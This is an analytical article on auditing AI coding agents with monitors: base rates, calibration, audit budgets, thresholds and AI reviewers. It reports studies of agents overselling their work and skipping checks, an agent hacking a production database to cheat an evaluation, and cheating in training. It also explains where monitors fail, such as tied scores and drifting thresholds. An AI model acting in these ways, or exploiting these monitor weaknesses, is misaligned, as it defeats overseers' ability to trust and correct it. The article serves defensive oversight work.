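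OpenAI has published flag counts for its own coding agents. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking that reads each session, including the agent's reasoning, within 30 minutes of its end and sends suspicious ones to people. In five months it covered tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate red-teaming. No real conversation triggered the highest level, meant for behaviour such as coherent scheming.

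If the total was at least 10 million, and conversations and sessions are the same unit, the monitor raised at most about one moderate alert per 10,000 sessions. Its false-positive rate at that level can't be much higher, since false alarms are only some of the alerts. But the alert count puts no upper limit on the base rate, because it excludes the cases that the monitor missed. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet confidently measure the monitor's false-negative rate in real traffic. Tarre notes that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, but employees presumably report what is easiest to notice. The absence of top-level alerts also doesn't show that there were no top-level cases. If the monitor caught only 1% of them, there would be an 82% chance of no alert even with 20 cases.

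*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, from the non-profit lab Transluce, examines how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. It covers 8,600 coding sessions, some from the public collection SWE-chat and some from the lab's own work. An LLM judge, Claude Opus 5, checked for overselling, where the agent describes its work to the user more favourably than the evidence supports, and monitor evasion, where the agent weakens or skips a check on its work without permission. A case counted as severe if the behaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going into production.

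| Sessions with the behaviour | SWE-chat, all | SWE-chat, severe | Transluce, all | Transluce, severe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Overselling | 34.7% | 1.8% | 5.7% | 0.1% |
| Monitor evasion | 14.7% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 0.0% |

These are shares of sessions that the judge flagged, and Transluce gives no measured precision for the judge. If it wrongly flagged even 1% of harmless sessions as severe evasion, more than half of the 1.9% would be false. To reduce false flags, Transluce staff checked severe cases by hand while refining the instructions, and had a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, argue against each severe verdict and decide whether to overturn it. A 1% false-positive rate would have produced about 37 severe evasion flags among the lab's own 3,671 sessions, but the reported rate of severe evasion there is 0.0%. The judge's false-positive rate was therefore probably well below 1% on those sessions,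 although the SWE-chat sessions may contain more harmless behaviour that resembles evasion.

Monitor evasion was about 20 times as common in SWE-chat as in the other collection, and one user accounted for 41 severe cases, almost half the total. Transluce suggests that this user's sessions contained many explicit review rules, whereas many other sessions had no review for an agent to evade. A company that took its base rate from someone else's sessions, or even from another of its own teams, could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

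The definition of harm matters even more because it changes the base rate. If 34.7% of sessions are harmful, a flag with a likelihood ratio of 11, like one from the first stage of the Claude Code classifier, is right 85% of the time. If only 1.8% of sessions are harmful, the same flag is right 17% of the time.

Nobody knows the base rate of catastrophic actions. If it were one in a million, a number chosen only for illustration, about 0.001% of the flags would be right. Transluce mentions a serious incident in which an internal OpenAI agent hacked the production database of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Estimating a rate from that incident would require knowing how many comparable runs there were. The rate can't be inferred from minor misbehaviour either, because the causes may differ. Severe evasion in these sessions often came from an agent too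 eager to finish its task, which is little evidence of how often an agent would deliberately cause a disaster.

Common misbehaviour also makes catastrophic actions harder to find. Flagging a session in which the agent skipped a test and claimed success is a false alarm if the monitor is meant to catch only catastrophic actions. Such sessions are very common and probably look more suspicious than most, so they could make up a large share of the false alarms.

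### Correcting scores for a changed base rate

Most test sets contain a far higher share of harmful runs than real traffic does, so a monitor calibrated on a test set will give scores that are too high in real traffic, even if it separates harmful from harmless runs equally well in both. Suppose half the runs in a test set are harmful, and 90% of the runs that score 90% are harmful. The prior odds of harm are 1 to 1 and the odds at that score are 9 to 1, so the score has a likelihood ratio of 9. In real traffic with a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the prior odds are 1 to 9,999 and the odds at that score are 9 to 9,999. Only about 0.09% of the runs that score 90% are then harmful, which is a thousand times lower than the score.

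The ROC curve, which doesn't depend on the base rate, stays the same.

For a monitor that is calibrated on the test set, the correction is simple. Let π be the base rate in the test set, π′ the base rate in real traffic and q the score. The corrected score q′ satisfies

q′ / (1 − q′) = q / (1 − q) × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)].

On the log-odds scale, this adds the same constant to every score. It is Platt scaling with a slope of 1 and a shift that comes from the two base rates, which is −9.21 in the example. The correction therefore leaves the ranking alone. For a test set that is half harmful and a real base rate of 1 in 10,000, it gives:

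| Score on the test set | Corrected score |
|---:|---:|
| 50% | 0.01% |
| 90% | 0.09% |
| 99% | 0.98% |
| 99.9% | 9.1% |
| 99.99% | 50% |

A run has a 50% chance of being harmful only if its test score is 99.99%. A monitor that scores in whole percentages can't give that score. The collection of 1,165 runs, 582 of them harmful, is also too small to verify it, because if the score is calibrated, only one in every 10,000 runs that receive it is harmless.

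The correction assumes that real traffic differs from the test set only in its mix of harmful and harmless runs. Within each group, every score must be as common in real traffic as in the test set. If harmless runs in real traffic scored 90% twice as often as those in the test set, the likelihood ratio would be 4.5 instead of 9, and the right score would be 0.045%. New kinds of harm can also violate the assumption. The ROC curve depends on the same assumption, so a change that invalidates the correction usually moves the curve too.

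The formula also needs the real base rate. If a company's guess is ten times too high, its low corrected scores will be about ten times too high. A company without a good estimate can still use likelihood ratios to compare runs, then multiply them by the prior odds once it can estimate the base rate.

### Precision-recall curves

A precision-recall curve, unlike the ROC curve, shows the effect of the base rate directly. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue that ROC plots can mislead people when one class is rare, because of an intuitive but wrong reading of specificity, the share of harmless cases that a classifier passes. For example, someone could easily misread Monitor B's specificity of 99% as meaning that nearly all its flags are right.

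Monitors C and D illustrate the advantage. When 20 of 100,000 runs are harmful and the false-positive rate is 0.01%, C's precision is about 5% and D's is about 40%. Nobody could read this difference off an ordinary ROC plot.

At a fixed base rate, though, the two curves contain the same information, because Bayes' rule converts each point on one into a point on the other. The precision-recall curve is easier to read for rare harm, but it is valid only for the base rate of the data used to draw it. On a test set that was half harmful, B's precision would be 99% instead of 1.8%. A company should therefore recalculate the curve for its own base rate before planning audits.

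Whether to summarise the curve by its area, known as AUPRC, is more controversial. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the common claim that AUPRC is better than AUC for comparing models when one class is rare. They show that both areas average the false-positive rate over the scores of the harmful cases:

AUC = 1 − average of f(t)

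AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of f(t) / r(t)

Here t is the score of a harmful case, f(t) is the false-positive rate with the threshold at t, and r(t) is the share of all cases flagged at that threshold. Dividing by r(t) gives false positives more weight near the top of the ranking, where the monitor has flagged few cases. The base rate π is the same for every model on a given test set, so it doesn't explain why the two areas would rank models differently.

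In the nine invented runs used earlier to build a ROC curve, a harmless run scored 8.8 ranks just above a harmful one scored 8.1, and a harmless run scored 4.9 ranks just above a harmful one scored 4.2. Swapping either pair raises the AUC from 0.75 to 0.80. Swapping the higher pair raises the AUPRC from 0.75 to 0.83, but swapping the lower pair raises it only to 0.77. McDermott and colleagues prove that correcting any adjacent pair in the wrong order improves AUC by the same amount, but improves AUPRC more when the pair has higher scores.

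Choosing models by AUPRC can put groups with a low base rate at a disadvantage. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups with base rates of 5% and 1%. They repeatedly generated a few random reshufflings of the ranking and kept the one with the best AUPRC. The ranking improved in the 5% group and got worse in the 1% group. When they chose by AUC, it improved in both. On four real datasets the effect was milder, and the results were mixed where the groups had similar base rates. A monitor's developer could have the same problem with different kinds of agent. If one kind often cheats at research tasks and another very rarely does something much worse, choosing by AUPRC would mostly favor monitors that are better at detecting the cheating.

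McDermott and colleagues also used a language model to help search more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that made the claim about rare classes. Of these, 167 cited nothing for it, and another 135 cited only works that don't make it. The most often cited source says that the precision-recall *curve* can be more informative, not that its area is a better way to choose a model. Saito and Rehmsmeier defend the curve, so the two papers conflict less than their titles suggest.

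McDermott and colleagues recommend using AUC to choose between models when nobody knows how people will use the model, or when misses are especially harmful. They recommend AUPRC when false alarms are much worse than misses and fairness between groups isn't a concern, as when chemists pick a few molecules for expensive experiments. Audits don't fully match either case. Missing a harmful run can be very damaging, but the argument for AUC depends on users setting a low threshold in response, and a company with time for 1,000 audits can't do that. Only the top of the ranking affects what its auditors find, which seems to favour AUPRC.

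But AUPRC can also be misleading about the top of the ranking. Monitor E, which identifies 2 harmful runs with certainty but doesn't separate harmful from harmless runs among the rest, has an AUPRC of about 0.10. Monitor B's is about 0.016 because its precision is low throughout. E's AUPRC is therefore about six times B's, and its Brier score was also better, although B is far more useful to the auditors.

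## From an audit budget to a threshold

A company's audit budget largely determines which threshold it can use, so a company with time for 1,000 audits doesn't need a measure that averages over every threshold. One equation links the budget, the base rate and the monitor's two error rates.

### The budget equation

Let b be the share of runs that staff can audit, and suppose they audit every run the monitor flags. With base rate π, detection rate d and false-positive rate f,

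b = πd + (1 − π)f.

For monitor B, harmful runs take up 0.0002 × 0.90 = 0.018% of all runs and false alarms take up 0.9998 × 0.982% = 0.982%, which together make the 1% budget. Solving for the false-positive rate gives

f = (b − πd) / (1 − π).

The detection rate must be between 0 and 1, so with a budget of 1% and a base rate of 0.02%, f is between 0.98% and 1.0002% for any monitor that uses the whole budget. These monitors all have nearly the same false-positive rate and can differ only in how many harmful runs they catch at that rate.

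On a ROC plot, the budget equation is a straight line that slopes down, while the ROC curve rises, so the two cross once. At a base rate of 0.02%, the line is nearly vertical, because each extra harmful run the monitor catches leaves room in the budget for one fewer false alarm, and one false alarm in 99,980 harmless runs hardly changes the false alarm rate.

When harm is common, the budget no longer determines the false-positive rate. With a 1% budget and the 2.4% base rate of cheating among Anthropic's research agents, monitor C would have a false-positive rate of about 0.5% and monitor D about 0.04%. C would catch about 22% of the harmful runs and D about 40%. No monitor could catch more than 42%, because there would be 2,400 harmful runs and only 1,000 audits.

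Pramod and colleagues define their budget as a limit on flagged *harmless* runs. They point out that when misuse is rare, this is effectively the same as a limit on all flags.

### Reading the threshold off past scores

The company can find its threshold without labeling any runs. It sorts the scores of its last 100,000 runs and takes the 1,000th highest. Nearly all of those runs are harmless, so the share that scores above a threshold is very close to the false-positive rate. The company can't find the detection rate this way, because the sorted list doesn't show which runs are harmful.

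Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PrefixGuard*, use a more careful version of this method. Their monitors predict whether an agent is about to fail its task, so successful runs take the place of harmless ones. They record the highest score that each of n past successful runs reached, sort these scores from lowest to highest, and place the threshold just above number k, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

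and α is the highest acceptable false-positive rate. With 136 past runs and a limit of 10%, k is 124, so at most 12 of the past runs are above the threshold.

The "+ 1" stands for the next run. If the next successful run comes from the same mix as the past ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 137 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it lands above number 124 is at most 13 in 137, or 9.5%. A limit of 1% requires at least 99 past runs and a limit of 0.1% at least 999, because with fewer runs k is larger than n and the method flags nothing.

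The limit holds only on average over many possible samples of past runs, so a threshold set from a single sample can flag far more or far fewer runs than intended. If the company used 1,000 past runs to set a threshold for a 1% budget, only about ten of them would be above it. The next 100,000 runs could then produce from about 480 to 1,700 flags by chance alone. With 100,000 past runs, the range would be about 910 to 1,090.

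On τ²-Bench, a customer-service test and one of the four benchmarks Huang and colleagues used, the average false-positive rates were between 10.8% and 13.1%, above the 10% limit in all six settings. This is probably less serious than it looks, because they set the thresholds on 718 successful runs and tested them on another 718, which gives a typical chance error of about 1.6 percentage points. All six settings also used the same runs, so they would tend to miss the limit in the same direction.

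### When traffic changes

A threshold set from past scores works only as long as new runs resemble old ones. Suppose the company launches a new agent that accounts for 10% of its runs, and 8% of that agent's harmless runs score above the old threshold. The share of flagged runs rises to 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 8% = 1.7%, so staff have 1,700 flags to review but time for only 1,000. If they review flags in order of arrival, they skip 41% of them regardless of score. They should start with the highest scores, which has the same effect as raising the threshold.

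The number of flagged runs can also fall. A new version of the agent might write in a way that gets lower suspicion scores from the monitor, and the old threshold might then flag only 400 runs. The staff would have 600 audits left over, and the company could lower the threshold to use them. A new version of the monitor also needs a new threshold, because one model may give an 8 as often as another gives a 9.

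The company could avoid these problems by ranking each day's runs and auditing the top 1%. That keeps the workload constant, but the ranking is complete only at the end of the day, which is too late to stop anything. It also gives a quiet day as many audits as a day with an attack. With a threshold updated from the last few weeks of scores, the company can flag runs during the day, and the number of flags can vary somewhat.

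Both methods can hide an increase in harm. If harmful runs become a hundred times as common, so that there are 2,000 in 100,000 runs, 1,000 audits can catch at most half of them, even with a perfect monitor. The threshold would rise to keep the number of flags at 1,000. The staff would see only that more of their audits found something, which they could easily mistake for a better monitor. The company should therefore also count the runs that score above a fixed threshold.

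### Why only the ranking matters

Suppose the company can audit exactly K runs, every harmful run does equal damage, and one monitor scores all the runs in a single stream. Write p_i for the probability that run i is harmful given its score. If the staff audit a list L of K runs and recognise harm whenever they see it, the expected number of harmful runs they find is

Σ p_i, summed over the runs in L.

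The best list contains the K runs with the highest p_i. If a list included run i but left out run j with p_j > p_i, swapping them would raise the sum by p_j − p_i, so that list isn't the best.

Now assume that a higher score always means a higher probability of harm. Then the K runs with the highest scores are also the K most likely to be harmful, so the staff can find them without knowing any of the probabilities.

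Recalibrating with a strictly increasing map doesn't change the order of the runs, so the staff audit the same top K and find the same harm as before, even if the new scores are perfectly calibrated.

The proof covers any number of audits, so recalibration can't help a company with a larger budget either. It still holds if auditors miss some harm, provided they are equally likely to recognise every harmful run. Recalibration can help if the damage varies between harmful runs or if several monitors share the same auditors.

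If a higher score doesn't always mean a higher probability of harm, as with monitor D's very low scores, the company could find more harm by reordering the runs. A strictly increasing map of the scores can't do this, because it keeps the runs in the same order.

The threshold has to change when the scores change. If the company kept a rule to audit every run scored above 50%, correct scores would leave the staff with nothing to audit, since even B's flagged runs would score only 1.8%.

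### Tied scores

The proof also assumes that the scores determine a unique top K, which may not hold because language models often give many runs the same score.

Suppose 3% of harmless runs get a 10 out of 10, along with 18 of the 20 harmful ones. A threshold of 10 flags about 3,017 runs and any higher threshold flags none, so no threshold that flags any runs fits a budget of 1,000. In an appendix, Pramod and colleagues state the general rule that if a share φ of harmless runs gets the highest score, every threshold that flags anything has a false-positive rate of at least φ.

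Two of their monitors had this problem on planted instructions, with floors of 63% and 86% against a limit of 10%. Every harmless run in that test contained a planted instruction, so the floors would presumably be much lower on ordinary traffic, but even a 2% floor is too high for a 1% budget.

Scoring a run by its highest message score makes ties at the top more likely, because every message is another chance to reach the maximum. If each message in a harmless run had a 0.5% chance of scoring 10, a run with 30 messages would have a 14% chance of at least one 10.

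#### Monitors that never raise an alert

Huang and colleagues found the same problem in monitors that are finite automata. An automaton is a kind of flow chart with a small number of states. Each step the agent takes moves the automaton to another state, and each state has a fixed risk score, so an automaton with 14 states can give at most 14 different scores.

Of 48 automata trained directly on data from four benchmarks, 25 raised no alert on any test run when false alarms were limited to 10%. These automata separated risky states from safe ones, but too many successful runs reached the riskiest state, so the threshold had to be set above that state's score to stay within the limit.

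Another set of automata, derived from a neural network, shows how this happens. On the WebArena benchmark, at most 12 of the 136 past successful runs could be above the threshold. Between 15 and 62 of the 136 reached the riskiest state, depending on the automaton, so none of these automata could raise an alert. The neural network didn't have this problem because almost every run had a different highest score.

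AUPRC, which measures the whole ranking, would not have revealed the failure. The silent WebArena automata kept 90% to 97% of the network's AUPRC. On another benchmark, increasing the automata's states from 9–14 to 80–167 reduced the number of silent automata from 13 to 1 but changed AUPRC by less than 0.03.

Rounding can affect which runs are flagged. Huang and colleagues place the threshold a tiny amount above the tied score to avoid flagging the tied runs. Their original software compared numbers at a lower precision, which erased that difference, so several automata flagged the tied runs anyway. This inflated the automata's detection and false-positive rates.

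#### Breaking ties

A monitor with no usable threshold can still help staff find harmful runs. In the example with 3,017 tied runs, staff can audit a random 1,000 of them and expect to find about 6 harmful runs (18 × 1,000 / 3,017). That is far fewer than 18, but 30 times as many as they would find with monitor A.

Random selection also works for live alerts, where the monitor can't wait to see all the ties. In one of the silent automata, 36 of 301 past successful runs (12%) reached the riskiest state. Alerting on every run in that state would exceed the 10% limit, but alerting on a random five in six would stay within it. The automaton would then catch about five-sixths of the failures that reach the state, instead of none. Auditing tied runs in order of arrival is worse than choosing at random, because runs from late in the day might never be audited.

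Breaking ties with any information about which runs are more suspicious is better than breaking them at random. Pramod and colleagues score each message five times with most of their models and take the average. Five whole-number scores from 1 to 10 have 46 possible averages instead of 10, so a run scored 10, 10, 10, 10 and 9 gets a 9.8 and ranks below one with five 10s. Averaging also makes the ranking depend less on random variation between samples.

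But averaging separates runs only if the model's scores vary between samples. The floors of 63% and 86% remained after averaging five samples, so the monitors gave most of those harmless runs a 10 in all five samples on at least one message. Taking more samples would help little with those runs.

Extra samples also cost money, but the company needs them only for the tied runs. Taking 20 more samples for each run in the top 3% adds an average of 0.6 samples per run across all runs. If the company can see the probabilities the model assigns to each possible answer, it may not need repeated samples. Pramod and colleagues score guard models this way, using the probability of the word "unsafe", which takes many more values than a 1-to-10 scale.

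### Adding an AI reviewer

Another way to break ties is to have a second, more expensive AI model review the runs that the monitor flags and pass only the worst to people. The budget equation applies to each stage separately, with a higher base rate at the second. Claude Code's classifier also works in two stages, although no person audits its final verdicts.

Monitor C catches 6 of the 20 harmful runs at a false-positive rate of 1%. At 10%, it catches 14 but flags about 10,000 harmless runs. If an AI reviewer reads all the flagged runs and passes on 90% of the harmful ones and 10% of the harmless ones, staff receive about 1,000 runs, of which about 13 are harmful. They find about twice as many harmful runs in the same number of audits, but the company also pays for about 10,000 AI reviews.

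This calculation assumes that the reviewer can distinguish runs that the monitor confuses. If the two models make the same mistakes, the reviewer will also rate the 10,000 false alarms as suspicious.

Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, tested a cheap first stage in front of an AI reviewer. Fixed rules pick out some of an agent's actions, such as sending data out after reading something sensitive. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then reads the agent's recent history and rates the action benign, suspicious or malicious. One malicious or three suspicious ratings flag the run. A language model had also revised the rules and the reviewer's instructions over five rounds, using examples of earlier mistakes. The test had 81 unsafe and 68 safe runs of office tasks:

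| What the AI reviewer reads | Detection rate | False-positive rate | AI reviews per run |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 |
| Actions chosen by the original rules | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 |
| Actions chosen by the revised rules | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 |

The revised rules cut reviews by 71% and lowered detection by about 9 points. The reviewer caught ten unsafe runs only when reading everything. In five of them, the rules had skipped the decisive action, which in two cases was a web browser click recorded only by an element number. In the other five, the reviewer read the relevant actions but rated them too mildly.

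The detection rates depend heavily on how one counts refusals. Anthropic's safety filters sometimes refused to process a record, mostly when it contained harmful material, and Zhang and colleagues counted each refusal as a flag. Of the 59 detections with the revised rules, 14 came from a refusal alone. Without them, the detection rate could be as low as 55.6%. Treating a refusal as a reason for an audit is sensible, but refusals depend on the provider's filter, which could change with the next update.

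The false-positive rate is also uncertain. On a separate set of 33 safe runs, the revised system flagged 24.2%, twice the rate under the original rules and instructions.

Even a 5.9% false-positive rate would be too high for the running example, since it would send about 5,900 harmless runs to people who can audit 1,000. The reviewer uses only three ratings, so there are few stricter thresholds to choose from. If "suspicious" ratings no longer counted, the false-positive rate would still be 4.4%.

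The revision method makes this more likely. A revision to the rules was accepted if it raised the detection rate minus the false-positive rate, minus a small penalty for cost. This gives one percentage point of detection the same weight as one point of false positives. In the running example, one point of detection is 0.2 harmful runs, while one point of false positives is 1,000 harmless runs. A company with a fixed budget should instead hold the false-positive rate at what its staff can handle and choose the rules that detect the most harmful runs at that rate.

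#### Reviewers that repeat the first verdict

An AI reviewer may also be influenced by the verdict it is checking. *Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026) simulated a supply chain in which six AI agents handled a delivery in turn and filed reports. The agents worked for one, three or six companies, depending on the version of the simulation. Some deliveries had a planted defect. An AI auditor read the reports and decided whether there was a defect and who had caused it.

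When there was no defect and no agent had reported one, the auditor accused nobody in 7,996 cases. When an agent had raised a false alarm, the auditor blamed an innocent party in 34.4% of cases when the agents ran on one model and 62.6% when they ran on another. It rejected many of the false alarms, but a reviewer that lets through a third or more of them is a weak filter for a monitor whose flags are wrong 98% of the time.

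In a related experiment on deliveries that did have a defect, Arslan removed a single clause from the reports, the one in which an agent named the step it suspected. Everything else stayed the same. The table shows how often the auditor found the true source:

| Agents and their suspicion | With the clause | Without it |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 Mini, wrong | 4.1% | 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, right | 70.5% | 55.7% |
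| Claude Haiku 4.5, wrong | 8.7% | 35.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, right | 80.6% | 71.6% |

Two stronger auditors, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, also did better without the clause when the suspicion was wrong. Arslan concludes that the benefit of removing the clause depends on how often the earlier conclusion is wrong and how much removal helps or hurts in each kind of case.

Since nearly all of B's flags are wrong, this seems to be a strong argument for hiding the monitor's verdict from the reviewer if every mistake counts equally. But mistakes on the few correct flags matter more, because catching harmful runs is the reason for having a monitor. If hiding the verdict lowered detection by 15 percentage points on B's 18 harmful runs, the reviewer would miss two or three more of them in exchange for fewer false alarms. That could be worthwhile if the time saved let the staff audit more runs. Detection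 might also not fall at all. In a second simulation, about software development, removing the clause did not clearly hurt performance when the suspicion was right. However, that task was to find the source of a defect, which is different from judging whether a run is harmful, so a company would have to test this on its own flags.

Pramod and colleagues saw a similar effect in a monitor they left out of their main results, in which one part summarised the untrusted content and another gave the verdict. About a quarter of harmless runs got the highest score. Based on a follow-up test, they attributed most of this to the summary's influence on the verdict. A second reading intended to break ties can therefore also create them.

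### What the auditors miss

So far the auditors in the running example have recognised every harmful run in front of them. If they don't, the share of all harm that the company finds is

monitor's detection rate × auditors' detection rate on flagged runs.

The table shows how many of the 20 harmful runs 1,000 audits would find on average:

| Auditors' detection rate | Monitor C (30%) | Monitor D (61%) | Monitor B (90%) |
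|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 6.1 | 12.1 | 18.0 |
| 80% | 4.8 | 9.7 | 14.4 |
| 50% | 3.0 | 6.1 | 9.0 |
| 13.6% | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |

The last row is a pessimistic case. It uses the 13.6% of dangerous commands that professional testers stopped in Anthropic's August 2026 test of its own product. The testers were approving prompts in a test environment. They were not trained auditors, and nobody had told them to look for dangerous commands.

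The testers' lower detection rate after 50 or more prompts is still a warning for auditors. A tester who reached that point had seen one dangerous command among more than 50 prompts, and B's auditors would see one harmful run in every 56. People also seem to pay more attention to a few substantial decisions than to a stream of small ones. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes but only 3% of its permission prompts, although a rejected plan needn't be dangerous.

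Anthropic also reports how often the testers and Claude Code's classifier disagreed about the same commands, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 |

Stopping a command only when both the classifier and a tester objected, as when a person must confirm each flag, would have stopped 137 of 1,053 commands, or 13.0%. Multiplying the two overall rates gives 12.1%, which is slightly too low because the testers caught a larger share of the commands that the classifier blocked (14.6%) than of those it allowed (5.2%). The second factor should therefore be the auditors' detection rate on the runs that this particular monitor flags.

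A second check adds little when it misses the same cases as the first. In the same data, an objection from either the classifier or the testers would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, but would have caught about 16 if their errors had been independent of the classifier's.

The product also helps to decide how long to spend on each audit. Suppose the staff recognise 80% of the harmful runs they audit, and could audit 2,000 runs instead of 1,000 by spending half as long on each. With monitor C, this would raise the monitor's detection rate from 30% to 40%, so the staff would catch more harmful runs overall if they still recognised more than 60% of those they audited. With monitor D, the detection rate would rise only from 61% to 66%, and the staff would have to recognise more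 than about 74%. Auditing fewer runs carefully is therefore more useful when the monitor places more of the harmful runs at the very top of its ranking.

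## Decisions that need calibrated probabilities

Staff with time for exactly 1,000 audits need only a good ranking, because changing the monitor's probabilities without changing the order leaves the same 1,000 runs at the top. But this assumes that the number of audits is fixed, that every harmful run does equal damage, and that one monitor scores one stream of similar runs. A company can rarely count on all three, and when one fails, staff usually need to know what probability of harm each score represents.

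### How many audits to buy

A budget of 1,000 audits is itself a decision. Write p for the probability that a run is harmful, a for the chance that an audit averts the harm, L for the loss and c for the cost of the audit. The audit pays if

p × a × L > c, or equivalently p > c / (aL).

Suppose an audit costs $50 and, if the run is harmful, has a 50% chance of averting a $1 million loss. The audit breaks even when the run's probability of being harmful is 50 / 500,000, or 0.01%. At that threshold, an average of 9,999 of every 10,000 audited runs are harmless.

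After recalibration, monitor B gives the runs it flags a 1.8% probability of harm and the others 0.002%. Auditing a flagged run averts an expected loss of $9,000, and auditing a passed run averts about $10, so the company should audit every flagged run and no others. If B's probabilities were ten times too high, its ranking of the runs would be the same, but the passed runs would get 0.02%, which is above the threshold. The company would then spend $4.95 million auditing all 99,000 of them, find the 2 harmful ones and avert $1 million in losses.

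Monitor C catches 30% of harmful runs at a false-positive rate of 1%. Its scores are finer, so probabilities that are too high or too low can both cost money. The table applies the 0.01% threshold to C's probabilities, assuming that auditors recognise all harm. Net gain is the loss averted minus audit costs.

| Runs audited | Audits | Harmful runs found | Net gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| C, correct probabilities | 30,100 | 18.0 | $7.5 million |
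| C, probabilities ten times too high | 77,300 | 19.9 | $6.1 million |
| C, probabilities ten times too low | 3,600 | 10.1 | $4.9 million |
| C, top 1,000 | 1,000 | 6.1 | $3.0 million |
| Every run | 100,000 | 20.0 | $5.0 million |

In the fourth row, the staff audit the right 1,000 runs, but at these prices the company should have paid for thirty times as many audits. It could not have worked this out from C's ranking alone.

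### Runs that an audit can't save

The chance that an audit averts the harm varies between runs. Staff can often restore deleted files from a backup, but they can't recall stolen data.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, studied a similar problem with agents that fail at ordinary tasks. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, they replayed an agent's run to a certain point, then tried letting the agent continue, handing over to an expert, and quitting from there. Where the predicted risk of failure was above 70%, handing over was best in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%, and the two kinds of case were mixed together across that range of scores.

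Platt scaling cut the calibration error of the agent's confidence score from 0.463 to 0.006. Even with new thresholds, the average shortfall from the best option was still 0.318, because scaling did not change the order of the scores. Training the same kind of model to predict the value of intervening instead of the risk of failure reduced the shortfall from 0.513 to 0.094.

Those results relied on an idealised expert, but the advantage persisted in a test on 300 new tasks with GPT-5.4 in the expert's role. A controller trained on the outcomes of interventions handed over fewer tasks than one that reacted to the risk of failure (35% against 48%), and more of its tasks succeeded (45% against 37%). The gains were small on two sets of reasoning problems, where the only help was a second attempt by the same model.

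So a calibrated probability supplies p in the audit rule but gives no information about a. A company that audits finished runs could estimate a separately for each kind of harm.

### Keeping costs out of the prompt

Telling a monitor how bad a miss is, so that it can make the decision itself, can distort the probability it reports. Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026), in *When Policies Change Probabilities*, tested this with four models that reviewed 720 code changes, half of which had failed their tests. One prompt described both kinds of error as equally bad. The other described accepting a bad change as ten times as bad as rejecting a good one and gave the resulting threshold of 9.1%. The evidence was the same under both prompts, so the stated probability of failure should have been too, but it moved by 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points on average.

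Much of that movement was ordinary variation, because the answers also changed when the researchers repeated a prompt word for word. The movement beyond that variation was between 2.0 and 6.8 points, and for one model it could have been chance. Two results are still worrying. Three of the models gave *lower* average probabilities of failure when failures cost more, and in one condition Mistral's model reported the exact threshold as its probability in 37 of 80 cases.

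The models' decisions also got worse under the second prompt, with a cost of between 1.4 and 3.7 per pair of changes, compared with 1 for rejecting everything. When Kudum and colleagues instead applied the same threshold in code to the probabilities from the equal-cost prompt, the cost fell to between 1.0 and 1.13. This was mainly because the threshold rejected nearly every change, so the probabilities were still too weak to support approvals. But the comparison favours asking a monitor for the risk alone and applying the costs in code.

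### Harms of different sizes

Suppose an agent may have damaged test data in each of 1,000 runs and leaked customer records in each of another 1,000. Each run in the first group has a 5% chance of damage, which would cost $2,000. Each run in the second has a 0.1% chance of a leak, which would cost $10 million. Staff who audit the 1,000 most suspicious runs would choose the first group and find, on average, 50 harmful runs with a total cost of $100,000. If they audited the second group instead, they would find an average of one harmful run, with a cost of $10 million.

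When harms are unequal, the best list contains the runs with the highest product of probability and severity. The same swap argument used for equal harms proves this. If audits differ in how much harm they can avert or how long they take, the staff should rank runs by expected loss averted per hour.

Some kinds of miscalibration don't change this ranking. If every probability is ten times too high, every expected loss is too, so the order stays the same. Uneven errors can change the order. A monitor that gave the first group 50% and the second 0.001% would put their expected losses at $1,000 and $100 per run, which reverses the right order, even though its ranking by suspicion, and therefore its ROC curve, would be unchanged. A strictly increasing recalibration would correct the list here, although it can't help when all harms are equal.

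Severity has to come from a source other than the probability, such as the systems and data the agent could reach. A single suspicion score from 1 to 10 may already combine probability and severity, since a model could give an 8 to either a probable minor breach or an unlikely disaster. Multiplying that score by severity would then count severity twice.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, show how much the choice of audits can matter during training. They trained models on programming problems with a weak test that the models could cheat and a stronger check too resource-intensive to run on every answer. The training method compares each answer with others to the same problem, so an undetected cheat gets the largest reward when few of the other answers pass. They therefore ran the strong checks first on problems with few passing answers, and cheating fell almost to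 zero in all three training runs. When they checked problems in random order, with the same penalty and budget rule, 36% to 52% of answers were still cheats late in training, and they used about twice as many checks. The numbers don't carry over to audits of deployed agents, because these checks took place during training and their value followed from the training method, but the reasoning for ranking checks by their value is similar.

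### One queue for several kinds of agent

A company may run the same monitor on several kinds of agent and send all the flags to the same auditors. Suppose a flag has a likelihood ratio of 100. A flagged run then has about a 0.1% probability of being harmful if the base rate for that kind of agent is 1 in 100,000, and about 9% if it is 1 in 1,000. Auditors who sort the queue by raw score would give both runs the same priority.

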